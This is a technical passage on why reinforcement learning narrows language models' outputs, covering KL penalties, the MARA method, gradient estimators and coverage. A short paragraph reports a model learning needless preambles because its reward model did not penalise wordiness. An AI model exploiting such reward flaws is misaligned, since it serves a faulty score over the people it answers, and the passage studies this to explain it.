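### When every correct answer has the same reward

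With verifiable rewards, two correct responses both score 1. The reward term in their log-ratio is zero, so the target keeps the reference model's ratio between them whatever $\beta$ is, as with B and C in the three-response example. If the reference model gives correct proofs by one method 99 times as often as by another, so does the target. Lowering $\beta$ moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones, but the rarer correct answers stay just as rare relative to the common ones.

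An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being varied, would help them somewhat. A bonus with weight $\eta$ multiplies the reference log-ratio in the formula by $\beta/(\beta+\eta)$. With equal weights on the bonus and the penalty, B would be 1.7 times as likely as C instead of three times. When the rewards differ, the formula divides the reward gap by $\beta + \eta$ instead of $\beta$, so the target is still very narrow if both weights are small.

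GX-Chen and colleagues count the preserved ratio as a failure, because they call a target multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability. Kruszewski and colleagues consider the same ratio ideal, because a policy that keeps it is as close to the reference model as an always-correct policy can be.

The two groups agree on the mathematics but judge the target's diversity against different standards. The reference model is the right standard for explaining why diversity *falls* during RL, and by that standard Kruszewski and colleagues have the better case. A target that preserves the ratios between correct answers explains why RL fails to make rare solutions more common, but not why they become rarer.

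Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, connects the two positions. Dymetman, a co-author of Kruszewski's paper, shows that a low $\beta$ can favour a narrow policy even when the target is broad, provided that the policy cannot match the target exactly. One example has three correct responses and two wrong ones, with these probabilities:

| Distribution | Correct 1 | Correct 2 | Correct 3 | Wrong (total) |
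|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Reference model without wrong answers | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Broad policy | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Narrow policy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The broad policy is much closer to the filtered reference model, but it is wrong 7% of the time, against 2% for the narrow one. When $\beta$ is below about 0.064, the narrow policy scores higher because its five-percentage-point advantage in accuracy outweighs its larger KL penalty. If training can reach only policies like these two, lowering $\beta$ reduces diversity even though the target's correct answers keep their proportions. This explanation requires both a low $\beta$ and an imperfect policy, so it belongs partly to each view.

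### Why a forward-KL penalty is not forward-KL training

Since forward KL is mass-covering, one might hope to preserve diversity by reversing the penalty:

$$J_{\text{fwd}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

This changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, if the reference model can produce at least one response with the maximum reward, the optimum is

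$$p_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. It has the same form as the end point that Vojnovic and Yun derived for GRPO, because GRPO's penalty has the gradient of this divergence.

In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.5$, the new target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19. B is still three times as likely as C, because B and C have equal rewards and so equal denominators. Reversing the penalty therefore doesn't make rare correct answers more likely relative to common ones.

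When rewards are unequal, the choice of penalty matters more than GX-Chen and colleagues suggest in concluding that both penalties tend to produce narrow targets at low $\beta$. Suppose that the reference model has only two responses, each with probability one half, and that their rewards differ by 0.1. At $\beta = 0.001$, the better response is about 200 times as likely as the other under the forward-KL penalty, and about $10^{43}$ times as likely under the usual reverse-KL penalty. Both targets are narrow, but under the forward-KL penalty the worse response would still appear about once in 200 samples.

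Nor does the reversed penalty turn training into forward KL minimisation. To see why, suppose that maximising $J_{\text{fwd}}$ were the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, \pi)$ for some fixed target $h$. The derivative of $J_{\text{fwd}}$ with respect to $\pi(y)$ is $r(y) + \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, while the derivative of $-\mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, \pi)$ is $h(y)/\pi(y)$. The two may differ by a constant $c$, which has no effect because probabilities must sum to one. Up to scale, this gives

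$$h(y) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \big(r(y) + c\big)\,\pi(y)$$

The second term contains the policy, so $h$ would change at every step of training. $h$ is fixed only in trivial cases, such as when all rewards are equal. The reward part of the objective is still an average over the policy's own samples, and the mass-covering argument applies only to the penalty. Minimising forward KL to the tilted target would require samples from that target, which rejection-sampling fine-tuning approximately provides.

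### MARA: changing the reward to widen the target

If the target is the problem, the remedy is to choose a better one. The log-ratio formula shows how much extra reward a rare response needs to become as likely as a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues turn this into a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adds a few steps to ordinary RL:

1. Sample a batch of responses from the policy, and compute the reward and the reference probability of each.
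2. Set a threshold $\tau$ for a good response. This can be a fixed number, or an upper percentile of the rewards in the batch.
3. Among the good responses, choose the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor $z$.
4. Replace the reward of every good response $y$ with the anchor's reward $r(z)$ plus a bonus of $\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. Leave the other rewards unchanged.
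5. Update the policy in the usual way, with the KL penalty still in place.

Substituting the new reward into the tilted target gives every good response the same weight, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.5$, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while C's reward rises to 1.55. The target becomes 0.12 for A and 0.44 each for B and C. At $\beta = 0.001$, C's reward needs to rise only to 1.0011, because such a weak penalty makes the target very sensitive to reward.

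In this update, the reference probability in a good response's new reward cancels the one in its KL penalty. The remaining term depends on the policy's own probability for the response, so it acts as an entropy bonus among good responses. Poor responses still receive the ordinary KL penalty.

However, MARA's target is uniform over individual responses, not over modes. If one method of proof can be written in a million acceptable ways and another in a thousand, the first method gets 99.9% of the probability the target assigns to the two. The problem is worse when a verifier checks only the final answer. Far more token sequences contain nonsense followed by the right answer than contain sound reasoning, so a policy that matched MARA's target exactly would mostly produce nonsense. In practice, the policy starts as a sensible model and rarely samples such text. MARA therefore depends on training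 that stops well short of its stated optimum, although the argument for MARA assumes perfect optimisation.

### What happened in experiments

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on a task with two equally good answers. They asked it to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and answer in a fixed format. Either number scored 1 if the format was correct, and anything else scored 0. They repeated the training with several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, and most runs reached a reward close to 1.

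With ordinary KL-regularised RL, all but one run ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

The result is good evidence that the remedy works, but not that the training target was already narrow. The two answers have equal rewards, so the tilted target keeps the original model's ratio between them. Unless the original model almost always answered 1, a perfectly trained policy would still give both answers. The runs that settled on 2 are even harder to explain this way, because the target favours 1 at every $\beta$.

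The path of training is a more likely cause. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a policy with one adjustable score per outcome that follows the exact gradient of expected reward. They showed that the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \pi(y_1)\,a(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\,a(y_2)$$

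where $a(y)$ is the reward of $y$ minus the policy's average reward. If both outcomes are correct, they have the same $a$, and the more common one pulls further ahead. In the three-response example without a KL penalty, B starts three times as likely as C. Solving the equations shows that it is 11 times as likely when 95% of responses are correct, and 24 times as likely at 99%.

A KL penalty adds another term to the rate, and that term eventually brings the ratio back to three unless training stops too soon. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they call collapse inevitable and say that their formula holds regardless of KL regularisation. Their remedy, like MARA, increases the reward for rarer correct answers. It divides each reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome, whereas MARA's bonus depends on the reference probability.

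GX-Chen and colleagues also tested MARA on open-ended questions, where a reward model replaces the verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They sampled ten answers to each prompt in a separate test set and scored them with a different reward model. RLOO in the table is a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

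| Method | Training reward | Test reward | Word-sequence diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

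MARA had the best test reward, the most varied wording and the most distinct answers, while RLOO had the highest training reward. The original model was clearly ahead on semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers are in meaning. On that measure, the forward-KL version of MARA tied with GRPO, and the reverse-KL version came last.

The reverse-KL version's lead over GRPO is small and could easily be chance, since the standard error for the number of distinct answers is about 0.25. The forward-KL version's lead is more convincing. Ordinary RL also did little damage in this experiment, since it increased variety in wording and barely changed the number of distinct answers compared with the original model. A task where the collapse was severe would be a more informative test of a cure.

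The last experiment used a model that designs drug-like molecules, limited to 10,000 reward evaluations per run. On one task, MARA found 6,834 unique molecules above a reward threshold of 0.80, while REINVENT, a standard RL method in the field, found 6,569. But when GX-Chen and colleagues counted groups of structurally dissimilar molecules, REINVENT found 67 and MARA found 59. This can happen because MARA's target spreads probability over individual molecules, not over families of them.

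### Whether a narrow policy is a problem

All of this assumes that a narrow policy is undesirable, which some alignment researchers disputed in online discussion of the argument by Korbak and colleagues. They argued that someone who asks a model for a decision usually wants the best option available, and that choosing at random among worse ones has no obvious benefit. If a user wants ten different ideas, they said, developers should reward the model for variety directly, because staying close to a model of internet text is an indirect way of getting it.

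This view is correct for a single answer and an accurate reward. In the three-response example, a policy that always answers B is always right. It is also true that the reference model's variety isn't worth preserving for its own sake, since much of it may be mistakes.

The case for variety is stronger when a model gets several attempts. Suppose one model always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. With one attempt, the first model solves 60% of problems and the second solves 50%. With four attempts, the first still solves only 60%, while the second solves 94%. As the critics suggest, rewarding the model for solving a problem within four attempts would take this benefit into account, but ordinary RL rewards each attempt separately.

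Korbak and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They noted that a full distribution shows how uncertain a model is, and that larger models' probabilities are often well calibrated. They also pointed out that the most likely output is often poor. Sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer can improve on it, but only if the samples differ.

Rewards are also imperfect, so the highest-scoring response may not be the best one. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives a small example from training the nine-billion-parameter model GLM-4-9B with a reward model that did not penalise long-windedness. The model learned to open its answers with needless preambles, and deleting them raised its quality score on a separate test from 2.74 to 3.30. A policy concentrated on the highest-scoring response would reproduce such a flaw every time. A stronger KL penalty limits this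 by keeping the policy close to text that the reference model would have written, which helps even users who need only one answer.

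## Why the model's own samples give a weak and noisy gradient

A narrow target can't explain why some runs in GX-Chen and colleagues' two-answer experiment settled on the answer 2. A third explanation is that the optimisation is at fault. RL gets information about its target only from responses the policy produces. If the policy rarely produces some mode, the average gradient towards that mode is small, and most batches contain no information about it.

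### The score-function gradient

Reverse KL to a target $p$ is the sum of $\pi(y)\big[\log\pi(y) - \log p(y)\big]$ over all responses. The policy appears in it twice, as the weight and inside the logarithm, so the product rule gives two sums:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y)\,\big[\log\pi(y) - \log p(y)\big] + \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

The second sum equals $\sum_y \nabla\pi(y)$, the gradient of the total probability. The total is always one, so this is zero. In the first sum, replacing $\nabla\pi(y)$ with $\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$ produces an average over the policy's samples:

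$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\ell(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big], \qquad \ell(y) = \log\pi(y) - \log p(y)$$

Statisticians call $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ the score, which is why this gradient is called the "score-function gradient". The trainer samples responses, computes the weight $\ell(y)$ of each, and moves the parameters against the weighted average of the scores. A response that is more likely under the policy than under the target has a positive weight, so the update makes it less likely. With the tilted target, multiplying the weight by $-\beta$ gives the KL-penalised reward used in REINFORCE, up to an additive constant.

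Adding the same number to every sample's weight leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over the policy's samples is zero. The trainer can therefore ignore the unknown $\log Z$ and may subtract a baseline.

Subtracting a good baseline from the weights reduces the noise. In the three-response example, at the start of training, the weights without $\log Z$ are 0 for the wrong answer and −2 for the two correct ones. Each response has a *logit*, an adjustable score that softmax converts into a probability. The average gradient with respect to B's logit is −0.36, and a single sample estimates it with a variance of 0.49. Using the average weight, −0.8, as the baseline lowers the variance to 0.13.

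Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, recommend subtracting a baseline from each sample's weight: the average weight of the other samples in the batch. This keeps the gradient estimate correct on average. When the model matches the target, all the weights are equal, so subtracting the baseline makes the gradient exactly zero for every batch.

### A mode that the policy has almost lost

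Suppose the target gives two modes, A and B, a probability of one half each, while the policy gives B only 0.001. Treat each mode as a single response with its own logit $\theta$. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, gives the exact gradients for this kind of policy:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)}{\partial\theta_y} = \pi(y) - p(y), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)}{\partial\theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big[\ell(y) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)\big]$$

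For B, the forward gradient is 0.001 − 0.5, or −0.499. The reverse gradient is 0.001 × (−6.21 − 0.69), or −0.0069. Both have the right sign, but the forward one is 72 times as large. As the policy's probability for B falls further, the forward gradient approaches −0.5 and the reverse gradient approaches zero.

| Policy's probability for B | Forward gradient (size) | Reverse gradient (size) | Chance that 64 samples include B |
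|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.046 | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.0069 | 6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.50 | 0.000014 | 0.006% |

The last column shows the more serious problem. Common optimisers such as Adam can compensate for a small gradient, because they rescale each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. But at a probability of 0.001, about 94% of batches don't contain B. With the average of the other samples as a baseline, the estimated gradient from such a batch is zero. A batch with one B gives about −0.108, sixteen times the true value. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal takes about 1,000 samples, which is roughly one divided by the mode's probability. Using the average weight as a baseline doesn't help, because nearly all the noise comes from whether the batch contains B.

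With 64 samples from the target, the forward estimate is 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.06. This comparison slightly favours forward KL, because in RL nobody has samples from the target. The trainer could instead estimate the forward gradient from the policy's samples, weighting each by $p(y)/\pi(y)$. B would then have a weight of 500 but still appear only once in 1,000 samples. The average would be −0.499 and the standard deviation of a single sample about 16, so the noise would be as large relative to the signal as it is for reverse KL. The direction of the divergence therefore explains the small gradient but not the noise, which comes from sampling from the policy.

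*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a more general result for language models trained with a KL penalty. If the reward varies little across the responses the policy produces, the gradient is close to zero, no matter how good the other possible responses are.

A real language model has shared parameters rather than a separate logit for each mode, so a batch without B can still raise or lower B's probability by changing how the model writes in general. The example shows only that such a batch contains no evidence about B's reward. It doesn't show how long RL takes to find rare answers, which is a question about exploration.

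### How sampling noise can choose between equal answers

Sampling noise can also create a gap between modes that are equally good and start out equally likely. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, state a theorem to this effect for RL without a KL penalty. The policy has a separate logit for every answer and is trained on a single prompt, which has several correct answers with a reward of 1 and one wrong answer with a reward of 0. Training uses either REINFORCE, with one sample per step and no baseline, or GRPO, with a group of samples per step. Under the theorem, if the step size is small enough, the policy converges to a single correct answer with probability one.

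The mechanism is easiest to see for REINFORCE with two correct answers, once the policy has stopped giving the wrong one. With step size $\eta$, sampling answer 1 changes the log-odds of answer 1 against answer 2 by $+2\eta\,\pi(2)$, and sampling answer 2 changes them by $-2\eta\,\pi(1)$. These changes cancel on average, so training with the exact gradient would never change a 50:50 policy.

Training on samples does not keep the split even. With $\eta = 0.1$, one sample of answer 1 makes the split 52.5 to 47.5. Answer 1 is now more likely to be sampled again, but its log-odds would rise by only 0.095 if it were, and would fall by 0.105 if answer 2 were sampled, so the log-odds still follow a fair random walk. Near the extremes, however, most moves are small and large ones are rare. At 99 to 1, 99 samples in 100 move the log-odds by only 0.002. The policy therefore wanders away from an even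 split and stays near one answer or the other for a long time. For small steps, one answer reaches 95% after about $13/\eta^2$ samples on average, or 1,300 samples at $\eta = 0.1$. If each update averaged over 64 samples, this would take 64 times as many updates.

The proof published by Dang and colleagues has a gap. They show that the leader's odds against a rival are multiplied by more than one on average, and conclude that the rival's odds against the leader must shrink on average. This doesn't follow, because the average of a reciprocal can be larger than the reciprocal of the average. The conclusion is false when there are two correct answers and no wrong one. The lead then follows a fair random walk with bounded steps, which can't move off to one extreme for good, so the lead must eventually change hands, though after ever longer waits. It is still true that the longer training continues,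 the more likely it is that one answer dominates at any given moment, which is nearly as bad for a training run of finite length.

GRPO differs because a group in which every answer is correct produces no update, so the random walk continues only while the policy still makes mistakes. The proof bounds the noise only for groups that mix correct and wrong answers, and these become rare as the policy improves. Noise probably matters most early on, when it gives one answer a small lead. The average update then widens that lead, as in the formula of Sinha and colleagues.

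A KL penalty counteracts this. Dang and colleagues show that if REINFORCE with a penalty converges, the correct answers keep their initial proportions, as they do in the tilted target. But the pull towards those proportions scales linearly with $\beta$, so when the penalty is very weak, noise can dominate for a long time. This is a plausible reason why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs ended on 2.

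The same paper reports RL experiments with Qwen-2.5-0.5B on school mathematics. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k for larger $k$ sometimes fell. This is consistent with the theorem, but also with the other explanations of diversity collapse, because the experiments did not vary the amount of sampling noise.

### Three ways to estimate the KL penalty

The KL penalty is also an average over the policy's samples, so the trainer has to estimate it too. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. In 2020 the researcher John Schulman described three estimators, now known as k1, k2 and k3:

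$$k_1 = -\log\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho$$

The average of k1 is the penalty by definition. The average of k3 also equals the penalty, because $\rho$ averages to one over the policy's samples. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and it is usually less noisy. The average of k2 only approximates the penalty, and does so best when the policy is close to the reference model.

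The table shows all three for the three-response example with $\beta = 0.5$, when the policy has reached the tilted target and the true penalty is 0.39.

| Estimator | Value for the wrong answer | Value for a correct answer | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −1.27 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| k2 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| k3 | 1.29 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

k3 loses its advantage over k1 when the policy has nearly lost a mode. If the reference model gives two modes equal probability and the policy gives one of them 0.001, k3 is 493 for every sample from that mode. Across all samples, the standard deviation of k3 is 16, compared with 0.22 for k1.

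An accurate estimate of the penalty doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient. Many programs add the estimate to the training loss and let automatic differentiation do the rest. The software treats the sampled responses as fixed, but changing the policy also changes which responses it samples. For any estimator $k$, the full gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

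and automatic differentiation computes only the first term. What that term contains depends on the estimator.

Because the reference model is fixed, $\nabla k_1 = \nabla\log\pi(y)$. This gradient averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise.

The chain rule gives $\nabla k_2 = \log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$. This is the score-function formula with the reference model in place of the target, so its average is the correct gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, even though k2 is the only one of the estimators whose value is biased.

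For k3, $\nabla k_3 = (1 - \rho)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$. The 1 contributes nothing on average, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k_3] = -\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

This is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the forward direction. (Tang and Munos call it "reverse".)

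The error changes where training ends up. At the tilted target, the gradients from the reward and the penalty should cancel. The reward contributes −0.14 to the gradient of the objective with respect to the wrong answer's logit, so the penalty should contribute +0.14. Differentiating k3 gives +0.22 instead, so the wrong answer becomes more likely until its probability reaches 0.24, the optimum under a forward-KL penalty. Differentiating k1 gives zero, so the reward drives the wrong answer's probability towards zero.

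Tang and Munos regard the regularising effect of k3 as an accident. The term $\rho - 1$ averages to zero and is there to reduce noise. Multiplying it by any number $\lambda$ leaves the estimated penalty correct on average but multiplies the gradient by $\lambda$, so the strength of the regularisation depends on a number that should not affect it.

An experiment on a policy with 100 outcomes, using four samples per update, confirmed the errors. When the only aim was to match the reference model, differentiating k1 made the policy drift away from the reference, while differentiating k3 brought the policy closer, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When a reward was added, differentiating k3 led to the optimum for the forward-KL penalty.

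The difference was much smaller in an ordinary RL run. Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics, and training with k3 reached similar rewards to training with the correct gradient at the same distance from the reference model. They suggest this was because the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of KL were nearly equal. When they trained a model of the same size to match a much larger model that was far from it, training with k3 made little progress.

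Rounding causes a separate error when the policy and the reference model are nearly identical, as they are at the start of RL. Amos shows that, in 32-bit arithmetic, both k3 and its derivative can be exactly zero when the log-ratio is $10^{-8}$. The tests don't measure how this affects training, and in RL the gradient from the reward may be much larger than the KL gradient anyway.

### Reward or loss

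Subtracting the estimate from the reward, instead of adding it to the loss, computes exactly the missing second term. For k1 the first term is zero, so using k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. But k3 needs both terms. Used only in the reward, it gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. In the example above, this gradient has the wrong sign, so the penalty makes the wrong answer even less likely and pushes the policy further from the reference model.

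Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with penalty weights from 0.05 to 1. The results largely match what the algebra predicts. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable, and most of the stable ones performed about as well as runs without a penalty. With k3 in the reward, performance collapsed partly or completely at every weight. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, and with k3 in the loss, which is GRPO's version. At a weight of 0.05, k1 in the reward gave Qwen an average relative gain of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions, and gave Llama 16% and 4%.

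Two other findings complicate the case for the correct gradient. Performance fell as the penalty weight rose, and using no penalty worked best in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code. The correct gradient also left the policy with lower entropy and a higher forward KL from the reference model than k3 in the loss did. So the error in GRPO's penalty may preserve some variety, as one would expect from a penalty that acts in the mass-covering direction. Shah and colleagues say these measurements don't explain the difference in performance.

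k3 is easy to correct. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, multiply it by $\pi(y)$ divided by a frozen copy of $\pi(y)$. This ratio always equals one, so the value of k3 doesn't change, but the ratio's gradient is $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, so the product rule restores the missing term. They also reduce the noise by computing the penalty exactly for the most likely next tokens and sampling only among the rest. This is possible because the model already calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. They limit the exact calculation to the top few tokens because storing every probability for two models would take too much memory. This method can't remove the noise that comes from which responses the policy samples.

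Developers still use all three estimators. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes k3 in the loss as the common choice for GRPO, and Amos notes that the developers of Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, used k2. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward, which is the correct version, in three popular training libraries (VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL). Users may have to select these settings. A fourth library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss term.

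### Partial gradients over a response

In practice, programs usually calculate the penalty token by token. Let $\lambda_t$ be the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model for token $t$, given the text before it. The penalty for a response is the average of the sum of these terms, and its full gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{s \ge t}\lambda_s\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right]$$

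Each token's weight includes the log-ratios of all later tokens, because an early choice affects the choices the policy faces later. It can omit the log-ratios of earlier tokens, which the choice can't affect. Tang and Munos point out that a loss built from separate token penalties keeps only $\lambda_t$. Such a loss gives only part of the gradient, even with a correct estimator for each token.

For example, consider a proof that starts with either "Suppose" or "By", where the policy and the reference model both give each word a probability of one half. After "Suppose" the two models agree completely, but after "By" the KL over the rest of the response is 2. The token-level gradient for the first word is zero, because the models agree on that word. The full gradient with respect to the logit of "By" is 0.5, so the full penalty makes "By" less likely.

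Researchers disagree about whether to include the later tokens. Zhang and Ba accept that the full gradient is correct for the stated objective, but argue that in long reasoning with a reliable reward, a token should not be penalised for everything that follows. They therefore keep the penalty at the token level. With their method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on a set of olympiad problems, against 50.8% with GRPO. But the method also replaced the fixed reference model with a moving average of the policy, so the comparison doesn't show whether the token-level penalty caused the improvement.

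Yao and colleagues, by contrast, add the sum over later tokens to GRPO. They report that in their main large-model experiment this gave a higher pass@16, higher entropy and less drift from the reference model than the usual token-level penalties. They also warn against subtracting the whole penalty from the reward, which is the obvious method. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so for a problem that the policy solves with probability $q$, it in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{q}$ instead of $q$. Subtracting the penalty before this division also changes the scale of the reward, so they apply the penalty after scaling the rewards.

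This seems to conflict with the success of k1 in the reward, but Shah and colleagues ran those on-policy experiments with RLOO, which doesn't divide by a standard deviation. The best place for the penalty depends on the rest of the algorithm.

### Samples from an older copy of the policy

All the derivations so far assume on-policy data. In large training runs, generating responses is slow, so some machines keep sampling from an older copy of the policy while others update the current one. Many programs also make several updates from each batch. In both cases, the samples come from an older policy $\mu$, and this causes two problems.

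Samples from an older policy have the wrong proportions. If the older policy produced a mode ten times as often as the current one does, that mode has ten times too much influence on the average.

Less obviously, constants no longer drop out when the samples come from an older policy $\mu$. The average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is zero over samples from $\pi$, but over samples from $\mu$ it is $\mu(y) - \pi(y)$ with respect to the logit of one response $y$. If the old and new probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, adding the three-response example's $\log Z$ of 1.27 to every weight changes the gradient by 0.127. Differentiating k1 gives an average gradient of zero on samples from $\pi$, but on samples from $\mu$ it lowers the probability of whatever the older policy produced and so pushes the current policy away from it. This fits the experiments of Shah and colleagues, in which k1 in the loss became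 more unstable with older samples.

The standard correction multiplies each sample by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$. This is exact on average, but the ratio for a whole response is a product over its tokens. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the ratio is about 21,000 if each token is 1% more likely under the current policy, and 0.00004 if each is 1% less likely. A few responses would dominate every batch. Programs therefore usually correct each token by its own ratio, which is less noisy but ignores the effect of earlier tokens. GRPO applies no correction to a penalty in the loss. Shah and colleagues conclude that all four of their combinations give biased gradients in this setting.

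A biased gradient can still lead to the correct optimum. At the tilted target, $r(y) - \beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ equals $\beta\log Z$ for every response. A squared loss that penalises differences in this quantity between responses is therefore smallest at the tilted target, whichever policy supplied the samples, provided that policy could produce every response. Tang and Munos note that only a squared penalty leaves the optimum unchanged when the samples come from another policy. REINFORCE with k1 in the reward and the average as a baseline follows the gradient of a loss of this kind if it leaves out the correction ratios. Older samples then change the path of training but not its end point, which may partly explain why this combination works well with them.

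Shah and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level allows older samples. Training could become unstable without a KL penalty, with the k1 estimator in the loss, or with the k3 estimator in the reward. It remained stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. They found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, where k1 in the reward again gave the better final model.

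## When correct answers are rarely sampled

In the examples so far, a policy that had nearly stopped producing one good answer could still learn from another, but on a hard problem it may have none to learn from. If a policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, almost every batch of 64 samples contains only wrong answers, and the rewards carry no information about how to improve. Learning then depends on the policy's *coverage*, which is how likely it is to produce a correct response when sampled.

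### Measuring coverage with best-of-N

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $q$, the first correct answer appears after $1/q$ samples on average. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage by averaging this cost over prompts:

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best responses} \mid x)}\right]$$

The best responses are those with the highest possible reward. When a verifier assigns the reward, these are the correct responses. A *small* $C_\pi$ means good coverage. In the three-response example, the reference model is right 40% of the time, so $C_\pi$ is $1/0.4 = 2.5$.

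Hard prompts dominate $C_\pi$ because it averages the reciprocals of the success probabilities. Suppose a model solves half of its prompts with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability 0.001. It is right about 25% of the time, but $C_\pi$ is 501. A single prompt that the model can never solve makes $C_\pi$ infinite.

The natural baseline is *best-of-N* sampling, which draws $N$ responses from a fixed model and returns the one with the highest reward. With a perfect verifier, its success rate is pass@k with $k = N$. It fails on a prompt with probability $(1-q)^N$, which is less than $1/(qN)$, so its average failure rate over all prompts is at most $C_\pi/N$. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of success.

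Best-of-N requires no training, so the number of samples it needs depends only on the original model's coverage. After successful RL training, one sample is enough. But if RL needs far more samples than best-of-N to find good answers, it is failing to use the coverage the model already had.

### A lower bound for algorithms that learn by sampling

One might hope that a cleverer algorithm could find rare correct answers with far fewer samples than best-of-N. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that in the worst case it can't. They measure coverage by comparing the tilted target with the reference model:

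$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_y \frac{p^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

When every reward is 0 or 1, the formula for the tilted target gives

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{q + (1-q)\,e^{-1/\beta}}$$

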